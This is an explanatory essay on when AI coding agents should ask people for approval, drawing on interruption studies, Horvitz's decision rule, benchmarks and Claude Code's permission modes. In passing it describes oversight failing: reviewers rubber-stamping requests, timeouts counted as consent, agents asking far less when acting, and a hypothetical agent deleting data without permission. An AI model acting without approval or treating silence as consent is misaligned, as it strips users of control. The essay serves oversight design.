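Not counting the interruptions themselves, people spent about 10% less time on the emails when the supervisor kept interrupting. They made no more errors and were just as polite, but they wrote slightly less and reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. Mark and colleagues suggest that people worked faster to make up for the time they expected to lose. Questions related to the task were no less disruptive than unrelated ones, although the workers in the 2005 study had found interruptions about their current work helpful.

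Other research, cited by McFarlane, found that interruptions improved performance on simple tasks and reduced it on complex ones. Altmann and Trafton mention a study of administrative workers in which the harm was hard to detect, perhaps because people used the time between interruptions more efficiently. Practising with interruptions also reduces the harm. In an experiment that Cutrell and colleagues describe, interruptions did much less harm by the third session, but they still disrupted people who had practised without them in the first two.

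However, interruptions may not always make people work faster and feel more stressed. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (Marsh, 2010) reports longer task times and no effect on stress. Mark's study also used short emails, which have little in common with tracing a fault through several files, and each interrupted set lasted only about 20 minutes. A developer might keep up the faster pace for an hour but not for a whole day of requests.

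### Waiting for an agent

In these experiments, a person leaves a main task and comes back to it. People who work with agents, however, often do other things while they wait for the agent. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily and then observed 16 people making videos or small web tools with an agent. In the ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds, and people left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits to answer messages, read email or look at lunch menus.

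Even after leaving, participants kept checking on the agent because it could finish, stall or need input at any moment. One said that "your vigilance is everywhere". Pu and colleagues call this divided monitoring and contrast it with the usual idea of a clean switch from one task to another. The possibility of a request therefore takes up attention even when none arrives.

The researchers also tested a side chat that pointed out decisions the agent had made and let people plan their next instruction. With it, people left the tab in only 7 of 63 waits and felt less scattered. Six participants noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. But the median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale, and five participants said they were interested partly because the chat was new.

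### The cost of one request

If the developer with three agents takes 20 seconds to read a request and decide, and another 60 to get back into the main task, each request takes 80 seconds. If the developer's time is worth $90 an hour, or 2.5 cents a second, each request costs $2.

All three numbers are assumptions. Twenty seconds lies between the 5 to 10 seconds that Aegis operators needed for a routine alert and the 30 to 60 seconds they needed for a demanding one. The 60-second figure is harder to defend because none of the studies above timed how long programmers take to recover their understanding of code. It is set at about 16 times the lag that Altmann and Trafton measured because a developer has more to reconstruct than a first click shows.

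| Assumed time to resume | Total time for one request | Cost at $90 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds (close to the laboratory lag) | 24 seconds | $0.60 |
| 60 seconds (the working assumption) | 80 seconds | $2.00 |
| 5 minutes (a deep problem) | 5 minutes 20 seconds | $8.00 |
| 23 minutes 15 seconds (the popular figure, misread) | 23 minutes 35 seconds | about $35 |

The cost also depends on when requests arrive. A developer who is already waiting for the agent has little to resume and may lose only the 20 seconds. Answering two requests in a row takes 100 seconds instead of 160, because the developer returns to the code only once. But the $2 figure leaves out stress, mistakes in the main task, work the developer never finishes, and the time the agent spends idle.

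Under the working assumption, three-quarters of the time lost to an interruption is spent getting back to work and only a quarter examining the request. Skimming therefore saves less time than it seems to. A developer who approves in two seconds without reading still loses up to 62 seconds, although getting back to work would probably be quicker after such a brief interruption. Reading properly takes 18 seconds longer, and the developer could notice that `exports` holds customer records only during that extra time.

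## Deciding which actions are worth a request

If an approval request costs about $2 of a developer's time, it is worth sending only when it prevents more than $2 of harm on average. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, worked out this kind of comparison in the 1990s for software that had to guess what its user wanted.

### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) explains the rule with LookOut, a program that read email in Microsoft Outlook and helped schedule meetings. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and drafted an appointment.

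The best choice depends on that probability and on how good or bad each outcome would be, which Horvitz expresses as a utility between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utility of an option is:

p × (utility if the user wants the action) + (1 − p) × (utility if the user does not)

The program calculates this for each option and picks the highest. Horvitz gives no utilities for LookOut, so the numbers below are made up.

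| Option | Utility if the user wants the action | Utility if the user does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With these numbers, the program should do nothing if p is below 29%, act if p is above 89%, and ask in between. Asking is never ideal, but it is never very bad, so it suits cases where the program is unsure.

The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating hard and a question would be more annoying, both utilities for asking might fall by 0.1. The program should then ask only between 43% and 78%. In some cases where it would have asked before, it now does nothing, and in others it acts without asking. For agents, the rule implies that a busier person should receive fewer requests, even though some of the actions that go ahead without approval will be mistakes.

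### Adapting the rule to approvals

LookOut's users knew whether they wanted a meeting, so their answer settled the matter. A person who receives an approval request may approve a harmful action by mistake. The adapted rule therefore has to include the detection rate. An agent should ask when:

(chance the action is unwanted) × (harm avoided by refusing it) × (detection rate) > cost of interruption and delay

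Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is $10. If it asks, the reviewer loses $2 of time, and the harm still happens if the reviewer misses it. Asking is worthwhile only if review prevents more than $2 of harm on average.

A reviewer who always catches the error prevents $10 of expected harm, so asking is worth the cost. If the reviewer has stopped reading most requests and catches only 13.6% of errors, asking prevents $1.36 of expected harm and is not worth the cost. The break-even detection rate is 20%. The formula leaves out the value lost when reviewers refuse useful actions by mistake. A designer whose reviewers often do this should add that value to the cost of asking.

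The $1.36 result shows only that this reviewer is a poor way to reduce the expected harm, which is still $10. The action may still be too risky to take. The table compares more options, assuming that the action is worth $5 if the user wants it, a backup costs 10 cents, and restoring it would take $50 of someone's time.

| Option | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Go ahead without asking | $10.00 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches every error | $2.00 |
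| Ask a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors | $10.64 |
| Skip the action | $4.95 |
| Make a backup, then go ahead without asking | $0.60 |

With a poor reviewer, skipping the action is better than asking or going ahead, and making a backup is better still. Horvitz similarly recommended that software do less, but do it correctly, when it is uncertain. When LookOut could not determine which day a message referred to, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing. An agent asked to free disk space could compress `exports` or move it to cheaper storage instead of deleting it.

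Some safeguards are harder to put in place than this one, and some harms are hard to estimate, such as the damage from leaking a file of passwords. A backup can't make those passwords secret again. To prevent the leak, the agent might need to work without access to the passwords or without a connection to unknown servers.

### Permission as a hard limit

Expected-utility rules are weak at governing permission because a large enough benefit can make them favour acting without asking, whatever the user has said. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends Horvitz's approach to agents based on language models, but treats authorization as a limit that no benefit can outweigh. Only verified consent counts as permission, even if the agent predicts that the user would agree. An agent that lacks permission can still ask for it.

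The formula is therefore most useful to the person who writes the rules. It helps them decide which permissions to grant in advance and which actions should need a request each time. An agent should not use it to justify an action that the user has ruled out.

Tang and colleagues also set a separate limit on the chance of severe loss, because a low average loss can include a small chance of a disastrous one. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $100,000 is an average loss of only $1, so an agent following the formula would not ask. A small company that could not survive the loss might reasonably want the agent to ask anyway, or want a rule that blocks the action.

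### The usual criteria

Designers rarely know the probability or size of the harm, so they use features of the action as a guide. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) covers five common ones: reversibility, effect on others, cost, novelty and the agent's confidence. The first three mostly indicate how much harm a mistake would do, and the last two mostly indicate how likely a mistake is.

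Reversibility matters because if someone notices a reversible mistake quickly, they only have to undo it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which rules block an action, allow it or send it to a person, depending on its reversibility and possible damage. A reversible mistake can still do harm before anyone notices it. The developer's agents could restore the live system's settings after overwriting them, but customers would have problems until somebody realised what had happened. Many irreversible actions are also harmless, such as sending a colleague a routine email.

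An agent has reason to ask before taking an action that affects other people, because those people did not agree to let it act and may be unable to reverse what it does. They may also hold the user responsible. But almost everything an agent does when handling someone's correspondence affects other people, so an agent using only this criterion would request approval for every message.

Cost is the easiest criterion to turn into a rule, because the agent usually knows the price before it buys. A rule might require approval for any purchase over $50. It would also need a limit on total spending, since ten $40 purchases would otherwise go through without a request.

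A price limit can flag the wrong action because it ignores whether the action can be undone. Suppose an agent wants to book a $900 hotel room with free cancellation and a $30 nonrefundable train ticket, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. A price limit between those amounts would trigger a request only for the hotel. But if cancelling the room takes $5 worth of effort, the expected loss is 50 cents for the hotel and $3 for the ticket. If each request costs $2, only the ticket is worth asking about. This assumes that someone will notice a wrong hotel booking before the cancellation deadline.

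Novelty is a reason to ask because nobody knows yet how often a new kind of action goes wrong. The user can also turn one answer into a standing rule that settles many later cases, so the first request may be worth far more than the action it concerns. However, a familiar kind of action can still be unsafe. After approving 50 harmless deletions, the developer may see nothing new in the request to delete `exports`.

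The agent's own uncertainty is the hardest criterion to rely on, because an agent can be confident about deleting `exports` and still be wrong. Uncertainty also doesn't measure the stakes. A 40% chance of a $2 mistake costs 80 cents on average, while a 0.1% chance of a $100,000 mistake costs $100. An agent that asks whenever its confidence drops below 90% would ask about the first but not the second.

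*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to confidence thresholds for clarifying questions. In its method, a model lists what the user might want, estimates how likely each possibility is, and simulates the possible answers to a question. The model asks only if the answers would improve the final decision enough to outweigh the burden of the question. The tests covered animal-guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, and a correct diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. The researchers set the value of a correct answer and the burden of a question here, whereas a designer of approval requests has to estimate both.

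The five criteria also leave out the detection rate, which varies between requests. A request is most useful when the answer depends on something the person knows and the agent doesn't. Most people know whether they want to spend $900 on a hotel room, but far fewer can tell from a one-line description whether a new setting will crash a server. Running that change on a test system first would probably catch more errors than asking a person to approve it.

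### How models apply the criteria

Designers can leave the decision to the model, which must then apply criteria like these itself. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how well ten models do this. The test includes 48 pairs of short scenarios, with the two in each pair meant to differ in only one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files. In one scenario, the agent proposes moving an image to the trash, where it stays for 30 days, and in the other it proposes deleting the image permanently. The model must choose to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information, or refuse.

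| What changes within the pair | Change in how often models chose to act (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user did not ask for this action | −78 to −100 |
| The action cannot be undone | −17 to −63 |
| A mistake would cost more | 0 to −65 |
| Other people will see the result | +2 to −17 |

The models responded most strongly to whether the user had asked for the action, and hardly at all to whether other people would see the result. They were much stricter about unrequested actions than the three computer science students who labelled the scenarios. A majority of the students would still have let the agent act in 8 of the 12 cases where nobody had requested the action. These figures are rough because each feature appears in only three types of situation, and 13 of the 24 pairs about reversibility and stakes also changed something else.

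Pochampally also gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to do themselves, with simulated tools and the option to ask the user. Every model asked less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause of the drop is unclear because the two tests differed in several ways, including that the models had to come up with the actions themselves in the second test.

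When three of the models also received written rules for when to ask, they made the right decision at least 97% of the time. This is a good reason for the designer or user to write explicit rules instead of telling the agent to use its judgment.

### What sorting the actions achieves

Three of the developer's 300 daily actions are harmful, so an agent that knew nothing else about an action could estimate its chance of harm at 1%. Requesting approval for all 300 would cost $600. If each harmful action would do $1,000 of damage, a reviewer who caught all three would prevent $3,000 of harm, but one with a detection rate of 13.6% would prevent only $408 on average, less than the requests cost.

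Suppose that rules pick out 30 actions that cannot be undone or that affect other people, and that these include all three harmful ones. Requests for the 30 would cost $60, and the poor reviewer would still prevent $408 of harm. Each request would be worth $13.60 instead of $1.36, because one in ten would concern a harmful action instead of one in a hundred. Sorting can therefore make a reviewer worth asking about some actions even if that reviewer isn't worth asking about all of them. Other safeguards would still have to deal with the remaining $2,592 of expected harm.

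However, the rules must catch nearly all the harmful actions. With a perfect reviewer, cutting the requests from 300 to 30 saves $540, but failing to flag one harmful action costs $1,000. People also disagree about which actions are risky, so two designers could draw up different lists of 30.

The $2 estimate may also be too low. If each request makes the person read the next one less carefully, it has a further cost that grows with the number of requests. A designer could raise the estimate to account for this. In the mathematical model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the more a question costs, the longer an agent should search on its own before asking. A simpler approach is to limit the number of requests.

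### A cap on questions

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested such a limit, which they call an interruption budget. They ran eight language models on 382 customer-service tasks in retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Another model played the customer, starting with a vague request and giving details only when the agent asked. The agents had either no limit on questions or a limit of one, two or three per task. Once an agent reached its limit, the software blocked further questions and instructed it to continue with the information it had.

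The researchers did not want to treat all questions as equally demanding, so they calculated an attention cost:

attention cost = sum over all questions of (1 + reading effort + avoidability)

A judge model rated how easy each question was to read, from 0 to 20, and how valuable it was, from 0 to 10. A valuable question asks for something that the task requires, that the user can supply, and that the agent cannot find in the conversation or look up. Each question counts as 1 unit plus its reading effort (1 minus the readability score divided by 20) and its avoidability (1 minus the value score divided by 10), so the total ranges from 1 to 3. For example, a question that scores 16 for readability and 8 for value counts as 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units.

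To check the formula, two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Leaving out ties, they found the conversation that demanded more attention according to the formula more tiring 75% of the time. The value of the questions explained nearly all of this, and their word count explained almost none. The annotators only read the conversations, so the result does not show how tiring the questions would be for someone in the middle of other work.

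The table shows the effect of each limit compared with unlimited questions. Reward is the score for completing the task.

| Most questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Reward kept | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The reward figures understate the loss from limiting questions, because agents that asked nothing still earned about 72% of the reward. The last column counts only the extra reward from asking, and agents limited to one question lost half of it. These agents kept 93% of the extra reward in online shopping, where a single message could ask about several preferences, but only 20% to 35% in the other three domains.

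Telling agents to ask sparingly, without enforcing a limit, reduced the demand on people's attention by only 16%. Agents also differed in how much they gained from their questions. On telecoms tasks with no limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points of reward from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. At the value Zhang and colleagues placed on attention, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with a limit of two or three questions and the other five with a limit of one, so no single limit would suit all eight.

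### Reviewing each question first

A limit controls how many questions an agent asks but not which ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a review step in which the same model checks each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers and what the agent has already found. The model can approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it.

At the same limits, this review reduced the human attention used by a further 13%, while the average reward fell slightly, from 44.7 to 43.9 points. It removed 20% of the least valuable questions but only 5% of the most valuable. Without the memory, the review blocked good and bad questions alike, and agents earned less reward for the same amount of attention.

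In online shopping, the review also mistook the options on a product page for the customer's preferences, so an agent that had seen which waist sizes were in stock might not ask which one the customer wanted. When the researchers required a specific reason for blocking a question, such as an earlier answer from the customer, reward rose by 5.2 points on the three models tested. A review step for approval requests could make a similar mistake if it treated the agent's ability to delete a directory as evidence that the user wanted it deleted.

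Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of the value-of-information method. Under the same limits, agents using it asked less valuable questions than agents without it, and earned 4.6 points less reward for the same amount of human attention. This version measured how much an answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty but ignored how much was at stake, so the experiment did not test the method that Dong and colleagues proposed. The result does show that a formula for deciding when to ask can do worse than a simple limit if its estimates are poor.

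### Whether a cap would work for approval requests

The results of this experiment depended on how the simulated customers behaved. With GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, the review step raised reward by 11.7 points when customers revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when customers followed the benchmarks' original instructions. Nobody knows which kind of customer is more realistic.

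The limits also applied only to discretionary questions, most of which were clarifying questions. They did not apply to confirmations and identity checks that the company's policy required. These required exchanges averaged about 3.7 per conversation, compared with 2.8 discretionary questions when agents had no limit. When the researchers added one unit of attention for each required exchange, the savings fell from 36–73% to 17–38%. Mandatory approval requests would also be exempt, so the experiment does not show that an agent can safely send fewer of them.

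If an agent has no questions left, it can guess which colour a customer prefers, and the worst result may be a return. But if it has no approval requests left and deletes `exports` anyway, it is acting without permission. A limit on approval requests therefore needs a rule for what the agent does once it reaches the limit. The safe default is to leave the unapproved action undone and continue with work that needs no approval.

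## Asking at once or letting the request wait

When an action needs approval, the designer has to decide whether the person must answer at once (immediate interruption) or can choose when to answer (negotiated interruption). The designer also has to decide, separately, whether the agent stops working while it waits.

### Blocking prompts

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode instead, where a second model reviews actions in the person's place. When auto mode is available, the prompt for a command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". A developer who is tired of prompts can use it to approve the command and avoid most later prompts.

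A prompt can also receive a keystroke meant for something else, as McFarlane warned. In Claude Code, Shift+Tab normally switches between permission modes, but at the plan approval prompt it approves the plan. Anthropic tells users to press Esc first if they only want to leave plan mode.

Behind the prompt, the software has to stop the run and later pick it up again. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for programmers, describes four steps:

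1. The run records a request instead of carrying out the action.
2. It returns the pending requests along with a saved copy of its state.
3. The programmer's application approves or rejects each request.
4. The application resumes the same run from the saved state.

LangGraph, an agent-building framework from the company LangChain, also saves the state and waits indefinitely. But when the answer arrives, LangGraph restarts the current step from the beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. If an agent emailed the team about deleting `exports` and then requested approval in the same step, the team would get the email twice. LangChain advises programmers to put such actions after the pause or make them safe to repeat.

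Waiting indefinitely for approval is no use if nobody is there to answer. When Claude Code runs non-interactively, it therefore denies any action that needs approval, unless the programmer has supplied a rule or some other way to decide.

### What it costs when both stop

A blocking prompt doesn't interrupt other work if the person is already watching the agent, but watching takes time too. Ten of the 12 daily users Pu and colleagues interviewed often watched their agents to catch mistakes, though this often felt like wasted effort. Eleven switched to other work during some waits. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour", and regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it. If a blocking prompt appears in a window nobody is looking at, the agent stops without the person knowing.

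Keeping a computer idle while an agent waits is a smaller expense. *Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) studied agents on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a hosting service that reserves a separate virtual machine for each conversation. The service does not charge for processor time while an agent waits, and Sreenivasa calculates that computing costs only a few per cent as much as the language model. Running out of virtual machines is a more likely problem. The test conversations lasted 33 seconds on average, but the service kept each machine reserved for another 15 minutes unless the client closed the conversation. Leaving conversations open therefore tied up 28 times as many machines as closing them promptly. Sreenivasa measured the time agents spent waiting for a model, but an agent waiting ten minutes for a person would presumably hold its machine too.

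### Lists, phones and agents that carry on

Many agents can wait for an answer. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed agents in detail and found that only five had to respond in real time. Seven involved human review with relaxed timing, five ran in the background, and three mixed these patterns. People who ran such agents said that even an agent that took five minutes was more than ten times as fast as giving the task to a colleague.

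Claude Code's agent view is an example of negotiated interruption. It lists all of a developer's background sessions, with those waiting for an answer near the top under "Needs input". Anthropic says in its announcement, *Agent view in Claude Code*, that developers previously had to keep track of several terminal tabs and an "overloaded mental ledger" of what to do next. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program sends a notification while the list is open, and in an ordinary session a small counter shows how many agents are waiting. The developer can select a session to see the exact question and how long it has been waiting.

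A developer can answer a clarifying question from this list. To answer an approval request, they have to open the session, where the agent posts a short recap of what happened while they were away. Opening the session takes longer, but it makes it harder to approve a command after reading only one line about it.

Requests can also wait on a person's phone. OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026) describes a commuter whose coding agent finds two workable approaches and needs the commuter to choose one. Approving a command may require more reading than that choice, and Ricouard (2026), in *Mastering Codex Remote for engineering*, concedes that a phone does not replace a large monitor for reading code closely. If the effect of a command is unclear, Ricouard recommends approving it only once, or refusing it and asking the agent to explain. Approving it once is poor advice for a command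 like deleting `exports`, since one approval is enough to lose the directory.

With both products, other agents can keep working while one waits, but the agent that asked usually stops. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for business software that lets that agent continue too. The software saves the exact action and gives the agent an identifier for the pending approval. The agent can then work on something else, tell the user about the delay or plan an alternative. If the approver agrees, the software carries out the saved action. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the reason.

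### A mathematical model of several agents and one person

An agent that can keep working must decide whether to ask now or look for the answer itself. If several agents ask one person, someone must also decide which question to answer first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* analyses both decisions for clarifying questions.

Its main example is a manager with several agents, each handling one purchase. Each agent lacks one detail, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, which may be in the records of earlier orders. The agent may also have work that does not depend on this detail, such as calculating each supplier's total price. It finishes its task when it has done this work and knows the missing detail.

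The model divides time into equal periods. In each period, an agent can search the records or do one unit of work, but not both. It can also submit a question to the manager and keep working or searching while it waits. If a search succeeds before the manager answers, the agent withdraws the question. The manager is available in each period with a fixed probability and answers at most one question at a time. A central controller makes all the decisions and tries to minimise the total of four costs.

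| Cost | When it arises |
|---|---|
| Delay | Every period in which a task is unfinished; higher for urgent tasks |
| Search | Every time an agent searches the records |
| Submission | Every time an agent submits a question, because the notification interrupts the manager |
| Answer | Every time the manager spends time answering |

A question that the agent withdraws in time incurs the submission cost but not the answer cost.

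Failed searches make further searching less attractive, because they suggest that the answer is not in the records. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

Here p is the initial chance that the answer is on record, and α is the chance that one search finds it if it is there. Suppose p is 0.6 and α is 0.5. The first search succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. It can fail because the answer isn't on record (probability 0.40) or because the search misses it (0.30). After a failure, the chance that the answer is on record is therefore 0.30 / 0.70, or 43%, so a second search has a 21% chance of success. If that also fails, a third search has a 14% chance.

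An agent with a pending question and no other work should keep searching for the answer itself as long as the expected saving exceeds the cost of a search. Suppose the manager is available half the time, a search costs 0.1, and the manager's answer and each period of delay cost 1 each. A successful search saves one answer and an average wait of two periods, worth 3 in total, so searching is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 3.3%. The chance is 4.3% after four failed searches and 2.2% after five, so the agent should stop after the fifth.

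When the agent should first ask depends on the submission cost, which is the cost of notifying the manager. The agent should ask at once if this cost is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

### Why an agent with other work may ask earlier

An agent with other work might seem to have less reason to hurry, but it can do better by asking earlier. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is on record, and one search settles whether it is. The manager is again available half the time. A search costs 0.1, and a submission, an answer and each period of delay cost 1. The expected total costs are:

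| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do loses no working time by searching for an answer. If it has other work, searching delays that work, whereas it can keep working while it waits for the manager to answer.

The saving in this example is only 0.05, but the chance that the manager has to answer a question rises from 50% to 75%. Letting the agent withdraw questions lowered the total cost in every setting the researchers examined, but in 19% to 40% of them it also increased the number of questions the person answered. This can happen because asking early is less wasteful when a question can be withdrawn. An agent that asks more often is therefore not necessarily making worse use of people's time.

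### Which question to answer first

A simple waiting list might score each question, for example by urgency, and put the highest-scoring one first. The researchers prove that no score calculated separately for each task always gives the best order. In their example, the manager is always available and one search settles whether an answer is on record.

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that the answer is on record |
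|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 instead of 6.14. If C is also waiting, the manager should start with B, for an expected total cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65. Answering A first would make both B's and C's agents wait, and they will almost certainly need the manager, while A's agent will probably find its own answer.

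Calculating the best plan for many tasks takes too long, so the researchers developed an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It calculates the lowest expected cost of each task as if that task had its own manager, and the lowest expected cost of each pair of tasks that share one. The extra cost of sharing is the pair's cost minus the two tasks' separate costs. For example, suppose two agents have no other work, only the manager can answer their questions, and their delays cost 4 and 1 per period. If the manager is available half the time, the less urgent task waits an extra two periods on average, so sharing adds a cost of 2. To estimate the cost that would follow each possible next step, the policy adds up the costs of the individual tasks and the extra costs for all pairs.

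In tests on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible, and at most 1.87% above it. It cost 18% less on average than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% less than searching once before asking, and 31% less than asking in random order.

Most of this gain came from weighing searching against asking for each task, not from coordinating the agents. A policy that did this but ignored the fact that the tasks shared a manager performed only about 1% worse than the pairwise policy. The gap grew with the number of agents, and with 48 tasks the pairwise policy performed 12% better. A developer with three agents might therefore gain little from coordinating them, provided each agent decides sensibly whether to search or ask.

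The researchers also tested the policies with language-model agents and a scripted person who always answered correctly. When searches were expensive, the pairwise policy cost 11% less than the policy that ignored sharing if the person was available a quarter of the time, and the same if the person was always available. Each setting had only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely.

### What changes for approval requests

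The mathematical model assumes that every answer is correct and that the hundredth takes the person no more effort than the first. For approval requests, this would mean that a reviewer never misses a harmful action, however many requests they have already answered. The model can therefore show how to save time, but not how many approval requests a person can review carefully. The researchers acknowledge that it also allows only one answer per period, whereas people often answer several requests in one sitting.

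An approval also differs from a missing detail because an agent cannot find permission by searching, unless the user has already given it in a rule. Finding that `exports` contains old reports would not authorise the agent to delete them. If no rule covers the action, the agent should usually request approval as soon as it has settled on exactly what to do, so that the person can answer while it does other work. It can still withdraw the request if it finds an alternative that needs no approval, such as compressing the directory.

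If no search can help and the agents have no other work, then according to the model, the person should answer the most urgent request first. But urgency measures only what is lost by waiting, not the harm a mistaken approval would do. Deleting `exports` is not urgent, so that request would go to the bottom of the list, and the developer might be in a hurry by the time they reach it. A list of approval requests should therefore also mark those that need careful reading.

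### When each method fits

Immediate interruption suits urgent approvals, such as shutting down the leaking server, and people who are already working closely with the agent. Otherwise, negotiated interruption is usually better because it disrupts the person's main task less.

Answering requests in batches can save considerable time. If the developer's three agents send 30 requests a day, answering them one at a time takes 40 minutes, at 80 seconds each including the return to work. If the developer opens the list five times a day and answers six requests each time, the total falls to 15 minutes, because the developer returns to work only five times.

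This works only if the agents can keep working after they ask. If each agent stops at its first unanswered request, no more than three requests can be waiting when the developer opens the list. Five visits would settle at most 15 of the 30 requests, and the agents would spend much of the day idle. To settle all 30, the developer would have to check at least ten times, or the agents would need other work to do while they wait.

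### How waiting requests go wrong

If agents keep working while they wait for answers, the list of requests is no longer limited to three and can grow all day. A developer busy with code may keep putting requests off, as McFarlane's players did with the matches. The agents may also start work that is useful only if the developer approves. Refusing would then waste that work, which makes it harder to refuse.

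Sometimes a request doesn't arrive. OpenAI's Codex documentation includes advice for users whose phone doesn't show an approval request, and the first step is to check that the phone and computer use the same account. An empty list of requests can therefore mean either that no agent is waiting or that the connection has failed. A designer could show when the list was last updated so people can tell the difference.

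Other requests go out of date. LangChain advises programmers to check prices, stock levels and policies again if there has been a long pause before the agent acts. The saved action in *Agent-First Tool API* ensures that the agent carries out exactly what the person approved, but the situation can still change. If a colleague puts new files in `exports` after the agent asks, acting on an approval that was reasonable in the morning could delete them in the afternoon. The software could compare the directory with its earlier contents and send a new request if anything has changed.

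Requests can also have a time limit, but then the designer has to decide what happens when it runs out. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends blocking the action if the review times out. Tsukuboshi's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout) for waiting for Claude Code* describes a setting for clarifying questions, off by default, that makes the agent continue with whichever option is selected when time runs out. Continuing without an answer is reasonable for a question about colours, but the same rule for approvals would count a missing reply as permission.

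Finally, people may rush through a long list of requests. A developer who opens 12 approval requests at the end of the day can press "y" 12 times without reading any of them. Software could also approve them automatically, as OpenAI's sample code does with every pending request. The code is only a demonstration, but an application that copied it unchanged would have no human review.

It can still make sense to answer several requests together. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a system called IsolateGPT, which groups related actions into one decision but keeps each action visible. A developer could reasonably approve deleting ten temporary files this way if the agent had created all of them. The request to delete `exports` should stay separate, because it would be easy to overlook when approving all eleven at once.

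## Screening requests before they reach the person

A mediator can hold a request until a better moment and still leave the decision to the person, or it can reduce the number of decisions the person makes by settling requests itself. McFarlane tested a simple mediator that held requests. Makers of coding agents have mostly built mediators that settle them.

### Picking a better moment

McFarlane's mediator only counted figures on a screen. *Empirical Validation of a Computer-Mediated Coordination of Interruption* (Gievska and Sibert, 2004) describes one that used much more information about the main task. Gievska and Sibert used the tank-planning game from Trafton and Altmann's studies, and first asked 15 people which parts of it were hardest. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated planning a mission at 4.5 and assigning tanks to it at 1.3. The mediator fed this information into a Bayesian network,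 a model that combines several uncertain clues into one probability, and held back interruptions at sensitive points.

Another 24 people then played four 15-minute sessions, with nine or twelve interruptions in each. The interruptions came at random in half of the sessions, and the mediator timed them in the other half. People resumed the game significantly faster when the mediator timed the interruptions. They also left fewer objects unclassified in the interrupting radar task and made fewer keying errors, but their overall accuracy and speed in that task did not change significantly.

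*Examining the Qualitative Gains of Mediating Human Interruptions during HCI* (Gievska, Lindeman and Sibert) reports that the same participants felt less annoyance, frustration and workload with the mediator, but not less stress or more satisfaction. Most of them never noticed that the two methods differed.

This mediator would be hard to build for approval requests because it relied on detailed knowledge of one game. Gievska and Sibert also assumed that delay was harmless, but an agent that stops to wait for an answer loses time. Above all, better timing does not reduce the number of decisions, so a developer with 300 requests a day would still have to judge all of them.

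### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode answers for the person in open-ended programming work, not just in the predictable tasks that McFarlane and Latorella had in mind. Anthropic's documentation gives the order in which the software considers each action:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow the action, forbid it or require a request to the person.
2. If no rule applies, actions that only read information go ahead, and so do edits to files in the project directory. There are exceptions for certain protected locations.
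3. A second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and keeps working.

Auto mode ignores any rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that many of these rules permitted almost anything.

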